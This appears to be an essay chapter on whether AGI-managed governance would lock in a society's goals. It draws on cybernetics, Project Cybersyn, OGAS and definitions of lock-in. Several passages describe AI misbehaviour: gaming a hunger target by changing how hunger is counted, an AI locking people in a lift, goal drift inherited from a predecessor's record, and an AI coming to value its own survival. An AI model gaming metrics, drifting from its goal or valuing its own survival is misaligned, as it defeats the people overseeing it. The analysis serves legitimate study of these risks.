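An order may not need to predict most shocks if it has enough reserves. Suppose that one harvest in ten fails completely, at random, and the order keeps nine years of food and refills its stores quickly after each run of bad years. It will starve only if ten harvests fail in a row. The chance of that happening in a million years is about 1 in 11,000.

The calculation changes if bad years come in clusters, as they did in the Yucatán. Suppose one harvest in ten still fails on average, but 70 per cent of failures are followed by another. Runs of ten failures will then come about once every 830 years, so the same stores will run out roughly 1,200 times in a million years. With reserves, the order does not need to know when a shock will come, but it still needs to know the odds.

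General competence can help where a stockpile of one particular thing would not. Nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine in reserve when the disease appeared, but Moderna had spent years working on a method for making many different vaccines. It settled on a design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, though testing and production took most of the year. AGI systems might switch even faster from repairing roads to nursing the sick, so their founders would not have to guess which skill the next shock would require.

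Planners can choose such preparations using *robust decision-making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, where people do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the results. Analysts test a plan in thousands of simulated futures rather than optimising it for the most likely one, then look for the conditions that make it fail and revise it. In a study of the Colorado River, for example, analysts searched for the combinations of low average flow and long drought that would leave its reservoirs too low.

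One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the gap between what a plan achieves in some future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. The numbers in this invented example show how much food each plan provides.

| Plan | Normal rain | Long drought | Sky darkened by an eruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm for the highest yield | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Build dams | 90 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
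| Mix crops and store food | 85 | 75 | 60 | 15 |

Mixing crops and storing food is never far from the best choice, so a planner can recommend it without deciding how likely an eruption is. But the planner might have missed a fourth possibility, a pest that breeds in food stores and spreads from them to the fields. If the three plans would then provide 95, 85 and 30, the largest regret from storing food would rise to 65, and the plan that looked safest would become the worst by this measure. An AI could examine far more futures than any human team, but it would still have to think of the pest, or something similar enough to expose the same weakness.

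The method also works poorly against an intelligent opponent, who will look for a future the planners left out. It cannot determine how much to spend on safety. Every granary uses land and labour that could serve another purpose, and no order can hold reserves against every shock.

Planners therefore try to keep their options open. The British government's plan for protecting London from floods, Thames Estuary 2100, postpones the choice of a replacement for the Thames Barrier, and officials watch the sea level to judge when they must decide. An order that had frozen only its goals could plan the same way. If its founders had also frozen the size of the granaries, its AI might see the pest spreading but have no authority to empty them.

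## Governing by feedback: cybernetic models and their limits

A planner who failed to foresee a pest could still notice that the granaries were emptying too fast and act on it. This is *feedback*, the use of results to correct the next action. It lets a government deal with shocks it did not predict, provided it sees the damage in time and has the authority to change course. In the 1940s engineers, mathematicians and biologists founded *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and some of their followers thought a whole country could be run by feedback.

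### From the thermostat to the granary

A thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the *set point*, the temperature somebody has chosen. The difference is the *error*. If the room is too cold, the heating comes on until the error is gone. This works whether the cold comes from an open window or a snowstorm, because the thermostat responds to the temperature, not its cause.

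Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, pointed out a drawback of this simplicity. The thermostat on a bath of warm water cannot react to a person approaching with a cold flask until the water cools. The more steadily it holds the temperature, the less information it receives about whatever is disturbing the water. Control by error can therefore never be perfect, though small errors can give enough warning to prevent large ones.

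A government that responds to a price only in proportion to its error will reduce the error but not remove it. Suppose the government wants grain to cost 10 coins a sack, and a bad harvest would push the price to 16. If it releases enough grain to lower the price by one coin for every coin above 10, the price settles at 13, which is 3 coins above the target and 3 below what it would have been. If the government released five times as much grain for each coin, the price would settle at 11. It could bring the price back to 10 by increasing its releases for as long as any error remained, but people would pay too much in the meantime.

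Acting on the cause can prevent the error. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, give the example of a cow standing in a stream of icy air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body makes extra heat before its blood cools. They call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to acting on the cause. But the cow keeps the slower mechanism, which responds to error, in reserve. A sensible government would do the same, since it can act early only on causes it has learned to recognise.

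### A machine that changed its own rules

A thermostat always follows the same rule. In March 1948 Ashby, an English psychiatrist, completed the *homeostat*, a machine that could replace its rules when they failed. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes a machine with four identical units, each with a magnet that moved a needle. Each unit sent electric current to the other three, so a movement in one needle disturbed the rest.

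The needles stood for what Ashby called *essential variables*, such as an animal's temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to live. While all the needles stayed near the centre, the connections between the units did not change. If a needle strayed too far, switches changed the connections at random until the needles settled near the centre again. Four switches with 25 positions each gave the machine 390,625 combinations to try. Ashby called this kind of adaptation *ultrastability*.

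An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. The first makes corrections under the existing rules. The second, which frozen institutions lack, changes the rules when those corrections are not enough. In a country, the first loop might be officials releasing grain as the law allows, and the second a legislature rewriting the law because people are still hungry.

Random search suits a machine that can try many settings an hour and survive the bad ones. If one set of laws in a thousand would end a famine, and a country needed a year to judge each set, the search would take about a thousand years on average. An AI could try the laws in a simulation first, which would be much faster and hurt nobody, though the result would depend on how closely the simulation resembled the country.

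Ashby chose the homeostat's purpose himself, and it was the only thing about the machine he could not rewire. Throughout his book he assumes that "outside considerations" have already fixed the goal, so he does not consider who may change the set point. He did warn that stability is not always good. Burning petrol, for example, tends to stay alight when disturbed, and a fireman would prefer it to be less stable.

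### How many responses are enough

A regulator also needs enough different things to do. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* puts a minimum on how many. Suppose a health service faces twelve diseases and has four treatments, and a given treatment leaves patients in a different condition for each disease. Each treatment can then cure at most one disease, so the service can cure at most four of the twelve. The same limit applies to any other condition a patient might end up in, because no more than four diseases can lead to it. Twelve diseases will therefore produce at least three different outcomes:

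fewest possible outcomes = kinds of disturbance ÷ kinds of response = 12 ÷ 4 = 3

To give every patient the same outcome, the service would need twelve treatments. In Ashby's phrase, "variety can destroy variety".

This assumes that no treatment has the same effect on two diseases. If each treatment could cure three diseases, four treatments might be enough for all twelve. Ashby extended his formula to cover such cases. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or reduce its random movement, yet usually finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. A full granary likewise helps after a drought, a flood or a plague of locusts.

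Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a fact about the world may overlook good options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, because he said the law owed nothing to experiment. A government cannot use it to work out how many kinds of shock are coming or which of them one response will cover. But the law does explain why a regulator with a fixed list of responses can do well for centuries and then fail when a new kind of shock arrives.

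Ashby argued from the law of requisite variety that Hitler's control over Germany, though said to be total, "amounted to just 1 man-power". A ruler can give orders to millions, but he can take in only so much information and make only so many decisions in a day. His subordinates make the other decisions, and they may have different aims.

One of the book's exercises shows how severe this limit could be. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits of information a day. Ten signallers bring him reports, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the 10 million he would need to counter every movement. A modern data link could carry all 10 million in a second or so, and a ruler with thousands of loyal AI copies could have them read it all. AI would do more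 to remove this limit than any other that cyberneticians identified.

### Whether control requires understanding

Conant and Ashby went further and argued that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They counted a regulator as best if it made outcomes as uniform as possible. If a regulator responds to the same situation in different ways, with different results, it could make outcomes more uniform by choosing one response more often, so it is not the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given situation must therefore lead to the same result, and keeping only one of them leaves the outcomes just as uniform. The simplest of the best regulators is a list with one response for each state of the system, and this list is the "model" in their theorem.

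That is much less than most people mean by the word. A man who takes an umbrella whenever it rains has a perfect list for staying dry, but he doesn't need to know anything about clouds.

The theorem also proves less than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims. They conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper does not strictly establish its claim even on its own terms. They also point out that researchers have built many artificial creatures that do their tasks without any apparent model.

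Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement, in which an agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings will stay in acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from its sensor readings. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's way of describing the agent. For example, a locked gate keeps people out of a field whatever they are planning, so an observer could attribute to it only the "belief" that anything might be outside. The proof also covers only systems without chance events.

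Neither theorem shows that an AI would have to understand a society to control it. A regime that wanted only to keep crowds off the streets might manage with a permanent curfew, which requires very little knowledge of the people under it. One that wanted its people to be healthy and prosperous would need to know far more. Conant and Ashby add that if the system's behavior changes over time, the best list of responses changes too. A frozen list of rules that was ideal when the founders wrote it will therefore gradually become wrong if the society changes.

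### Governments as nervous systems

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied these ideas to states in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He thought that a government's success depended less on its force than on how well it steered, and he suggested looking at four things. *Load* is how much change it has to deal with, *lag* is how long it takes to respond to news, *gain* is how strongly it responds, and *lead* is how far ahead it can see. Deutsch also described power as, in a sense, "the ability to afford not to learn". A dominant institution would have more of that ability than any government in history. His scheme is a useful set of questions, but nobody has found a way to measure a state's lag or gain as an engineer measures a motor's.

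Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, tried to turn cybernetics into a design. His *Viable System Model*, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), divides any organisation that can survive on its own into five functions:

1. Units that do the work, such as factories or hospitals.
2. Coordination that stops the units from disrupting one another.
3. Management of the units as a whole, including their budgets.
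4. Study of the outside world and the future.
5. Policy, which settles what the organisation is for.

Each working unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, and so do the units within it. This was Beer's answer to requisite variety. No ministry could have a response for everything that might go wrong in a thousand workshops, so each workshop should deal with its own problems and pass on only those it could not solve in a set time. Managers can fit almost any organisation into the five functions, which makes the model useful for diagnosis but hard to prove wrong.

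### Chile's Project Cybersyn

In July 1971 Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in the Chilean government. President Salvador Allende, an elected socialist, was nationalising industry faster than his officials could learn to manage it. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how Beer came to Santiago that November and designed a system with four parts. A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over long distances, would collect figures from the factories. Software would check these figures for unusual changes, a simulator would let officials try out policies, and an operations room would display the results to the people making decisions.

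Beer could use only one mainframe computer, but the team found 400 telex machines that an earlier government had bought and left in storage. The software classified a sudden fall in a factory's output as a passing accident, a lasting drop or the start of a trend. Officials could then focus on the few factories that needed attention, instead of waiting for thick monthly or yearly reports.

In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike against Allende and nearly stopped the movement of goods. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, keep track of its own trucks and send fuel and materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive.

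Officials appear to have used only part of the system during the strike. Another account, also called *Project Cybersyn*, finds no sign that they used the software or the operations room, and notes that telegrams would have done the same job. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet.

Edwards (2026) tried to measure the effect in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*. He estimates that the strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. He used monthly figures for twenty sectors to predict how much the loss of trucks would hurt each one. The four sectors the government prioritised did better than predicted, by 17 index points on average. Their advantage over the other sectors was at the 90th percentile of what chance would produce, meaning that about one in ten random choices of sectors would have looked as good.

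The gains were also concentrated where the state owned the firms, supply chains were simple and soldiers helped with distribution. Any of these might explain the result without the telex. In food and drink, where coordination was hardest, priority brought no measurable protection. So Cybersyn may have helped, but mostly in industries that were easier to coordinate.

Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort". That seems harsh, since the team was still building the system when the country fell into crisis. Flores himself came to doubt that Cybersyn could cope with runaway inflation, the loss of foreign credit, falling copper prices and hoarding. The system monitored factories, but the gravest threat to the government came from the armed forces, who overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and brought the project to an end.

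### The Soviet network that nobody built

In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began to plan a computer network for the whole Soviet economy, later known as OGAS. Up to 20,000 local centres would report to one or two hundred regional ones, which would report to Moscow. Glushkov warned that without such a system, planning would occupy the country's entire adult population by 1980.

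The Politburo declined to approve the full plan in 1970. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry between ministries more than a lack of computers. The finance ministry and the statistical administration each feared losing influence to the other. Factory managers also had reason to dislike the plan, because they kept hidden reserves of labour and materials to meet their targets, and accurate daily reports would have exposed those reserves. During the 1970s the ministries built hundreds of separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

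OGAS therefore shows that officials may refuse to install a sensor that would monitor them, but it offers little evidence about whether a computer could have run the Soviet economy. AI officials with no budgets or careers to protect would not resist in this way, but the people who had to hand over control to them might.

### Delay, and trouble moved elsewhere

Feedback can also make matters worse when everyone cooperates. In the earlier example, the government wants grain at 10 coins. If it takes a month to learn the price, then each month it releases grain according to last month's price, or buys grain if that price was below 10. Without any action, the price would be 16.

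| Price cut for each coin above 10 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 coins | 16 | 13 | 14.5 | 13.75 | 14.1 |
| 1 coin | 16 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 coins | 16 | 7 | 20.5 | 0.25 | 30.6 |

Under the gentle policy, the price settles near 14. Under the middle policy, it never settles, because each time it reaches 10 the government stops releasing grain and the price jumps back. Under the strongest policy, each correction is larger than the error that caused it, and by the fifth month grain costs nearly twice what it would if the government had done nothing. A government that responds late must therefore respond mildly or act on forecasts.

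Even a fast and well-tuned controller cannot reduce every disturbance. In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published a result, now known as *Bode's integral*, that applies to a wide class of feedback systems. If a controller weakens disturbances at some frequencies, it must strengthen those at others. A controller that halves the swings in one band of frequencies might double them in another band of the same width, or make them about 7 per cent larger across a band ten times as wide. If the system would run out of control on its own, as a bank panic does, the total amplification must exceed the total reduction.

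Engineers prove this result for simple linear systems. Societies are not such systems, so nobody can calculate how much a government will amplify one kind of swing by smoothing out another. But the result is a good reason to doubt any claim that a regulator has calmed everything at once, because it may have calmed only the disturbances its managers chose to watch.

### Targets and local knowledge

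A regulator acts on its sensor's readings, and people can change those readings without changing the conditions they measure. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a measure becomes less reliable once a government uses it for control. When the English health service told ambulance crews to reach the most urgent patients within eight minutes, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that some services had recorded a suspicious number of response times just under eight minutes.

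A machine can meet its target without serving the purpose behind it, and this requires no intent to cheat. Battle built a small wheeled robot on the principle of the homeostat. It rewired itself at random if the light falling on it became too dim. Many of the stable arrangements it found simply made it spin on the spot, because staying in one place was often the easiest way to keep the light constant and nothing in its essential variables ruled that out. Similarly, an AI told to keep recorded hunger below 1 per cent could meet the target by feeding people or by changing how the hungry are counted.

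Even honestly reported figures leave things out. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which buyer will wait a week. The people who have this knowledge could not send it all to a planner, but prices let them act on what others know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any know why. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the anthropologist James Scott described how governments simplify what they govern so that they can measure it. In the 1970s Tanzania moved millions of people from scattered homes into planned villages, where what the farmers knew about their old soils was much less useful.

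Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how an automated system can make the same mistake. From 2015 it looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and honestly claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she had no job. Her yearly total was correct, but the calculation ignored when she had worked. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method.

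Gaus, who follows Hayek, adds that correcting the side effects of one policy can undo what the policy achieved.

### Which of these limits AI would remove

AI could shorten the time a government takes to collect information and decide what to do. It could not make wheat ripen or children grow up faster, so farming and schooling policies would still take a long time to show results. A good forecast would help, because a government that knew what its last order was about to do would not repeat it. Bode's limit would apply to an AI as much as to a person, as long as it was responding to errors. It could avoid the limit only by detecting a cause before it had an effect.

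Whether an AI would reduce gaming is harder to judge. It could check ambulance times against phone records and patients' own accounts, which would make it much harder for crews to lie. But the AI might also become better than any crew at satisfying the wording of its instructions rather than their purpose, and nobody could check its work as closely as it checked the crews' work.

AGI would weaken Hayek's argument most. If machines ran both the workshops and the planning ministry, much of the local knowledge about production would already be in the system and could reach the centre in full. Knowledge of what people want would be harder to collect, because people often discover it only when they have to choose. An AI could ask everyone every day, but people who feared the government would give the answers it wanted, as Kuran's citizens do. A government that had stopped letting people choose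 would also lose the best way to find out what they want.

### What governments have handed over

Official announcements show that governments are much more willing to use AI as a sensor or adviser than to give it the power to decide. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office with an AI system that would connect federal and local laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services. The system would track the effects of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

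The cabinet described a feedback loop with people in the middle, although news outlets ran headlines saying that AI would write the country's laws. Federal laws still go through the cabinet and need the president's signature. In June 2025 the government also announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

Britain has used AI for a smaller part of the same work. In 2025 its government reported that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, which officials then checked. The tool saves them time, but sorting can lose local knowledge, such as a remark that fits no theme.

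Kazakhstan went further in October 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system had joined its board as a voting member. The other members, all human, can outvote it.

Diella, the AI system that Albania named as its procurement minister, has less power than its title suggests. It began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In December 2025, a court ordered house arrest for two senior officials of the state agency that developed Diella, after prosecutors accused them of rigging tenders.

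## Whether adaptation managed by AI counts as lock-in

Governments that use AI today still set their own goals. The founders of an order run by AGI might fix its goal once and leave everything else to the AI. Under this arrangement, called *managed adaptation*, the AI would rewrite taxes, water rights and criminal law whenever conditions changed, always to serve the same goal. A visitor who returned every fifty years would find different laws each time and might think the society was unusually open. Whether it is locked in depends partly on what lock-in means, and the people who have written most about it define it in different ways.

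### Four definitions

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) is mainly concerned with disasters. He writes that humanity would lose its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures", such as extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes a more general definition from the same book, that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Under this definition, lock-in depends on what people are able to change.

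Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires a decision about whose abilities count. If an AI holds the password to the file that stores its goal, but its designers built it never to want to change that goal, it is hard to say whether change is possible. They instead define lock-in by how predictable an outcome is. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations.

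One feature of a society can become locked in while another becomes harder to predict. An observer might at first give each of ten religions a 10 per cent chance of becoming the world's official faith. If one of them has a 95 per cent chance after a new order is founded, religion is locked in. The same observer might become less sure about water law, because the AI could now replace it in a week.

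The physicist Jess Riedel, a co-author of that paper, had earlier used a narrower idea of lock-in. If the single agency that makes the world's highest decisions is an AGI whose values do not change, those values are locked in. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) discusses whether an AGI could fix its goals permanently.

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls the definition of lock-in by Finnveden and his co-authors the best he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, and he also worries about powerful people who could change society but never do. He looks for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good the future is likely to be. He sees no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence.

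### Five orders compared

The definitions classify only some orders the same way. Each order in the table is assumed to govern its whole world, so no foreign power can end it.

| Order | Almost impossible to change | Far fewer likely outcomes | One AGI ruler with stable values | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule fixed | Yes, while enforcement works | Only if the order is likely to last | Only if one AGI runs it | Only if its effects last |
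| Every rule open to revision, goal fixed | Yes for the goal, unless the AI counts as able to change it | Yes for the goal, no for the rules | Yes | Yes |
| One unamendable clause | Only for what the clause protects | Only for what the clause protects | No | Depends how far the clause shapes the rest |
| Dictator who could change course but never will | No | Yes | Not strictly, since he is human | Yes |
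| Closed to everything except voting or reflection | Yes for the procedure, no for its results | Yes for the procedure, no for its results unless they are predictable | No | Depends how far the procedure steers the results |

An institutional order that fixes every rule may be the least likely to lock anything in, even though it looks the most frozen. If a long drought is likely to break it within a few centuries, a well-informed observer will still regard the distant future as open.

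The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. It bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in lawmaking, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Parliament has amended the rest of the document more than sixty times. Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution, though jurists dispute whether the protected principles would still bind them. The clause therefore locks in a few principles at most, and a foreign conquest could still end it.

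The definitions differ most clearly in the case of the dictator. He could free his prisoners tomorrow with a single order, so their situation is not almost impossible to change. But if he never will, their future is as settled as if he could not. The prediction-based definition handles this case better, but it is harder to apply. Nobody has watched millions of civilisations, so people would have to guess what the dictator will do, which is harder than finding out who has the power to free the prisoners.

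Finnveden and colleagues admit that the prediction-based definition also fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind. They think an order that only voting or moral reflection could change might be a good one, but even that order would need some lock-in to stay open. If voters had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanently abolishing their own right to vote, the chance of their doing so within 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent.

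### The argument that a fixed goal is enough

The case for calling managed adaptation lock-in assumes that a society's goals matter more to its long-run future than its particular rules do. This is true of demanding goals. A regime that exists to spread one faith to every home will shape schools, marriage and music under any tax code, while one that exists only to keep a family on the throne may leave them alone. Founders therefore lock in only as much of the future as their goal covers, which may be little if the goal is undemanding.

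A further premise is that the AI changes a rule only when the change serves the goal. A plague or a failed harvest would then affect how the AI pursues the goal, but would never be a reason to abandon it. Ashby's homeostat likewise could rewire everything except the purpose he had given it.

The argument also requires that nobody else can replace the goal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the constitution of a world government could last an extremely long time if AI helped entrench it, because the government would have no competing states. If all three premises hold, far fewer goals remain likely after the founding than before, which is lock-in by the definition that Finnveden and his co-authors prefer.

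Flexible rules strengthen this conclusion. When an order cannot change its rules, a shock that breaks the rules may destroy the goal along with them. Suppose a rigid order has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking in any year, and so about a 61 per cent chance of lasting a century. If managed adaptation cuts the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent, the chance of lasting a century rises to about 99 per cent. Historically, constitutions that were easier to amend have tended to last longer, which supports this, though people used those amendments to change goals as well as rules.

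Some writers doubt that a fixed goal could work for so long. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of human values goes out of date, and that AI built on one is safe only if its developers keep updating the statement. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that having many values, some of them conflicting, helps living things adapt to circumstances that no amount of intelligence could have predicted. On this view, an AI with one goal would be less able to adapt than the people it governed.

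These are good reasons not to build such an order, but weaker reasons to expect it to fail. A regime that wants to preserve the values of 2050 will not mind if its subjects hold different values by 2200, as long as they cannot overthrow it. Evolution favoured organisms with many values partly because they had competitors, and a dominant institution would have none. The argument's doubtful assumption is that a goal can stay the same while an AI applies it to a world the regime's founders never saw.

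### When interpretation becomes drift

Founders might order their AI to ensure that people honour a river god by bathing in the river every spring. If the river dries up, the AI could pipe in water from elsewhere, move the ceremony to a lake, or let people pray beside the empty bed. Each choice is a reasonable reading of the order, and the next shock will require another choice. After enough of these changes, the founders might not recognise the ceremony.

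*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example on a smaller scale. The researchers told the AI model GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the AI locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Later, told that time had passed, it applied the same laws but let them out, because it judged that holding them longer risked more harm than good.

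Courts face the same difficulty, and they limit it with precedents, appeals and records of what lawmakers intended. He and colleagues argue that the methods now used to train AI on written principles have nothing comparable. They tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling AI systems which method of interpretation to use. Each made a panel of AI judges more consistent. In a frozen order, though, consistent judges could still all agree on a reading that the founders would have hated.

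Legal safeguards also leave open how far interpretation can go. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court considered an amendment that allowed a body appointed by parliament, instead of a court, to review the state's telephone taps. Five judges held that this adjusted the principles that Article 79(3) protects from amendment without abandoning them, and three dissented. The majority's reading left the clause's wording unchanged but made it protect less than the dissenters thought it should.

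### Asking the original AI

If each new reading builds on the previous one, small departures add up. Suppose each reading has a 1 per cent chance of departing from what the founders meant, and nobody corrects the departures. After 100 readings, the chance that the order is still faithful is about 37 per cent. If each reading instead started from the founders' own intentions, the chance of error would stay at 1 per cent per reading.

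This is the attraction of storing the original AI and restarting it whenever a hard case comes up. The restored copy would have learned nothing since the founding, so its values could not have drifted. It would still need to hear about the case, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that what an AI has learned has changed its values:

- Its wishes plainly contradict a value that the founders stated clearly.
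- A less-informed copy, given a short and accurate summary of those wishes, is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- Its verdict changes with the order in which it hears the arguments.

MacAskill compares the method to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, rather than leaving that to the Supreme Court. The comparison also shows a weakness in the method. Madison and Hamilton had campaigned for the Constitution together, but in 1791, less than three years after its ratification, they disagreed over whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Madison thought it did not, but as president in 1816 he signed the charter of a second national bank, as he had come to accept that years of practice had settled the question.

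If the Madison of 1791 could have been restored in 1816, he might have accused President Madison of drift, and the president might have replied that he had learned something. The text of the Constitution doesn't settle which of them was right. Finnveden and colleagues say the answer depends on the goal, and acknowledge that their safeguards could block changes of mind that many people would welcome.

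The briefing is another weak point, because the restored copy would depend on records kept by systems that might have drifted. In a similar test, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), researchers told AI models to maximise a fictional fund's profits in a simulated stock market, while messages and news urged them to cut emissions instead. All the models except an older one, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then showed the other models the record of GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted and had them take over. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others seemed to know the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in all the settings.

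In a related test, several models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A restored AI might make a similar mistake with an army or court system that its predecessor had built for another purpose. The experiment is only a rough guide, since it used commercial models from 2025 and earlier and ran each test ten times. Those models were also continuing somebody else's work, whereas a restored judge could be told to distrust the record. The results suggest founders would need to protect the archive as carefully as the AI.

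If restored copies could not agree on a case, Finnveden and colleagues think a cautious institution could choose a second-best option that was clearly not catastrophic, and keep its AI away from the troublesome argument in future. They point out that even an incoherent set of values could last if the institution prevented progress in philosophy. But a shock can force an institution to make a choice it would rather not think about. If there is vaccine for half the population and the goal is to protect every life equally, the AI has to decide what "equally" means, and it can't avoid the decision by waiting.

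### Organisations that changed their goals to survive

Drift can begin without a hard question of interpretation. Sociologists call it *goal displacement* when an organisation starts to serve its own survival, or some other means, instead of its purpose.

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to control floods, generate power and develop a poor region. To win local support, the Authority gave the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers, a large say in its farm programme. The colleges defended the Authority against its enemies. In return, it neglected poorer farmers, opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help them, and gave up a policy of keeping broad strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

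David Sills described a happier case in *The Volunteers* (1957). Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it raised money through an appeal called the March of Dimes. In 1955 a vaccine it had paid for proved effective. The Foundation had nearly achieved its purpose, and Sills expected it to find another rather than close. It turned to birth defects in 1958 and still exists as the March of Dimes.

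Both organisations depended on people who had careers, friends and local loyalties. AI officials might have none of these, and an AI might shut itself down once it had finished its task. But a frozen order would need its AI to value survival at least as a means, and the AI could come to value survival for its own sake. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in AI agents, calls this *intrinsification*. Every agent in the study drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure, which is what managed adaptation would require. The later results from Menon and Saebo's team suggest that newer models resist such pressure much better, at least in short simulations.

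Displacement would defeat the founders, but it would not necessarily free anyone else. An order that lost its religion and kept only the aim of surviving could be just as hard to remove. If most frozen orders predictably ended up this way, the drift would itself be a kind of lock-in.

### Whether the end of forced change would be a loss

If AI absorbed every shock, people would lose one of the ways bad institutions have ended. But shocks have a mixed record. The Black Death helped free serfs in western Europe but not in the east, and the Great Depression helped drive out a dictator in Chile and bring one to power in Germany. Nobody has a reliable count of how often shocks have improved institutions and how often they have worsened them.

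Shocks can end good governments as well as bad ones. Suppose societies could be scored from 0 to 100, and the order that follows a collapse scores 50 on average. Ending an order that scores 20 brings an average gain of 30, and ending one that scores 80 brings an average loss of 30. Neither figure counts the deaths caused by the collapse. Forced change is therefore worth having only where the existing order is much worse than its likely successor, and nobody can confine droughts to those places.

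Institutions can also improve without a disaster. In 1959, Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections, but in 1971 they voted about two to one in favour, with no famine or invasion in between. Women's campaigns and the example of neighbouring countries helped change opinions. Younger voters replacing older ones may also have contributed, and MacAskill worries about losing this source of progress if people stop dying or can choose their children's values. That could be a greater loss for institutional progress than losing the pressure of droughts.

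A society could keep change going on purpose. Karnofsky imagines one that enforces some diversity, and even randomness, to prevent any group from settling the future. Laws that expire unless voters renew them would create some of the same pressure to change as an earthquake, with far less harm.

These gentler methods work only if rulers allow them. Swiss women could persuade the men who had the vote, but people under a hostile AI-run order might have nobody to persuade. A breakdown in the system that controls them could be their only chance, even if it were unlikely to lead to something better. Losing shocks as a force for change would therefore matter most under orders that absorb shocks best and whose rulers are least willing to listen.

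### Who can change the set point

In practice, an observer can identify lock-in without being all-knowing by asking who can change the order's goal (what Ashby's engineers would call its set point), how they can change it, and whether a shock could ever give them a reason to do so.

| Order | Who can change the goal | Means | Could a shock give them a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule fixed | Only rebels | Force | Yes, if the rules fail people who can still rebel |
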